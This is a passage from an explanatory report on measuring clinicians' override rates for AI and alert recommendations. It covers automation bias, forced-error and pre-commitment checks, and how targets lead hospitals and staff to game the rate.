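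| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 98% | 80% |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Fewest wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted | 0 | 170 |

For system A, an override rate of 3% is close to the 2% we would expect from perfect users. For system B, the same rate means that clinicians accepted wrong advice for at least 170 patients. A fixed lower limit of 2% would pass both systems, and one of 5% would flag both. The correct lower limit comes from the share of recommendations that are wrong, estimated by the same kind of chart review.

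Even the right override rate can be misleading for a very accurate system. According to AHRQ, clinicians may become less vigilant when AI models rarely make errors, and so fail to catch the few that occur. Override rates are a poor way to detect this loss of vigilance. A clinician who reviews 100 recommendations from system A has about a 13% chance of encountering no errors. A careful clinician and one who accepts everything could then both have an override rate of zero.

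AESIA's forced errors, which test clinicians with recommendations known to be wrong, would give a clearer answer than override rates. If one group rejects 18 of 20 such recommendations and another rejects six, the second group is accepting too many errors, whatever its usual override rate. ThinkTech suggests similar spot checks but warns that people may behave differently if they know they are being tested. Planted errors could also harm patients, so simulated cases are safer than live ones.

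A hospital could also record the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's, as interviewees suggested in Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*. The log would contain the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, so a reviewer could tell whether the clinician already agreed with the AI or changed their mind. This takes extra time, and clinicians who have already formed an opinion may reject good advice that contradicts it. The method would suit a difficult diagnosis better than a routine prescription.

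Telling users how far to trust each recommendation may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). If such ratings work in practice, they should raise the override rate for wrong recommendations and leave it low for right ones, a change that the overall rate could easily hide.

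Clinicians can also rely too much on the absence of an alert. Health Education England's interviewees worried that staff under pressure might assume a patient was at low risk because the AI hadn't flagged them. A lower limit on the override rate would not detect this kind of automation bias, because cases the AI misses never enter the log.

### When the rate becomes a target

An override rate becomes less informative once managers or clinicians have a reason to change it. Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts a month, of which 200 are warranted. Clinicians follow 120 of the warranted alerts and 40 of the others, for an override rate of 84%. Managers then set a target of 70%. The hospital could reach it in several ways:

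| Change | New override rate | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off alert types with 500 alerts, 490 of them overridden | 350 of 500 (70%) | Clinicians lose ten alerts a month that they used to follow |
| Turn 200 alerts into hard stops, 170 of which clinicians used to override | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | The software blocks some dangerous orders and some appropriate ones |
| Clinicians accept 150 more alerts, then place the same orders again | 690 of 1,000 (69%) | Patients get the same treatment, with more work for staff |

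Switching off alerts may be an improvement. In this example, it spares clinicians 490 overrides but loses ten alerts that they followed. If all ten were warranted, switching off the alerts is worthwhile unless each of the ten did at least about 49 times as much good as an unwarranted alert does harm. A manager who looks only at the override rate would miss this comparison, and would have just as much reason to switch off an alert with the same override rate that prevents deaths.

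Using hard stops to meet a target is more dangerous because they prevent an override whether or not it was right. If 140 of the 170 overrides were of unwarranted alerts, the hard stops would block 140 appropriate orders a month, or delay them until a pharmacist or specialist approved them. The override rate would also depend on whether the hospital counted hard stops. Without them, it would be 670 overrides of 800 alerts, or 84%, the same as before.

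Accepting an alert and then reversing the decision is the easiest change for clinicians to make. The repeated orders in the Seoul emergency department show that this happens even without a target. Schaffer describes a similar workaround at IU Health, where clinicians typed a single dot in a mandatory documentation field so they could continue in the record system.

A minimum override rate would give clinicians an incentive to reject correct recommendations. If a hospital required them to override at least 5% of recommendations from a system that is right 98% of the time, they would have to reject at least 50 of every 1,000. Only 20 of those 1,000 would be wrong, so clinicians would reject at least 30 correct ones.

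Hospitals can spot these responses more easily by reporting a few other measures alongside the override rate. The number of alerts per 100 orders would show suppression. The number of hard stops, and how long they delayed treatment, would show whether blocking had replaced overriding. Checking for the same order within 48 hours would catch many reversals. It would also help to use the override rate to choose which alerts to investigate rather than to rank clinicians, because the quickest way for clinicians to improve their rank is to click "accept".

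### The case for fixed thresholds

A big advantage of fixed thresholds is that they take very little work to apply. An analyst needs only an afternoon to find every alert with an override rate above 90%. By contrast, reviewing 200 charts for each of Mayo Clinic's roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts would mean 300,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of work, or about 25 people working full time for a year.

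IU Health's experience also suggests that speed can matter more than precision when an alert system is in very poor condition. Its leaders considered a literature search and outside software but decided the problem was too urgent, so they began removing rules after little analysis. They cut the number of alerts by more than two-thirds in eight months. Estimating the warranted share first would have left clinicians with millions of extra interruptions in the meantime.

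A fixed threshold is also harder to dispute. The derived ceiling depends on B, C and D, so a committee that wants to keep its alert can choose values that justify it. With C at 1 and D at 3, raising B from 20 to 60 lifts the ceiling from 83% to 94%. A hospital can limit this by agreeing in advance on a few fixed ceilings that reflect the stakes, such as 95% for alerts about life-threatening harm and 50% for reminders about cost or paperwork.

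The threshold works best for deciding which alerts to examine first. A 90% trigger is reasonable as long as crossing it leads to a review and alerts below it aren't exempt forever. A hospital could also review a small random sample of alerts below the threshold each year, which might catch one like the kidney alert above. Alerts about rare but deadly problems also need a review before anyone removes them, because they can be worth keeping at override rates well above 90%. After the cuts at IU Health, emergency department colleagues complained to Schaffer about an alert with a 95% override rate, and he checked whether the rule behind it was valid.
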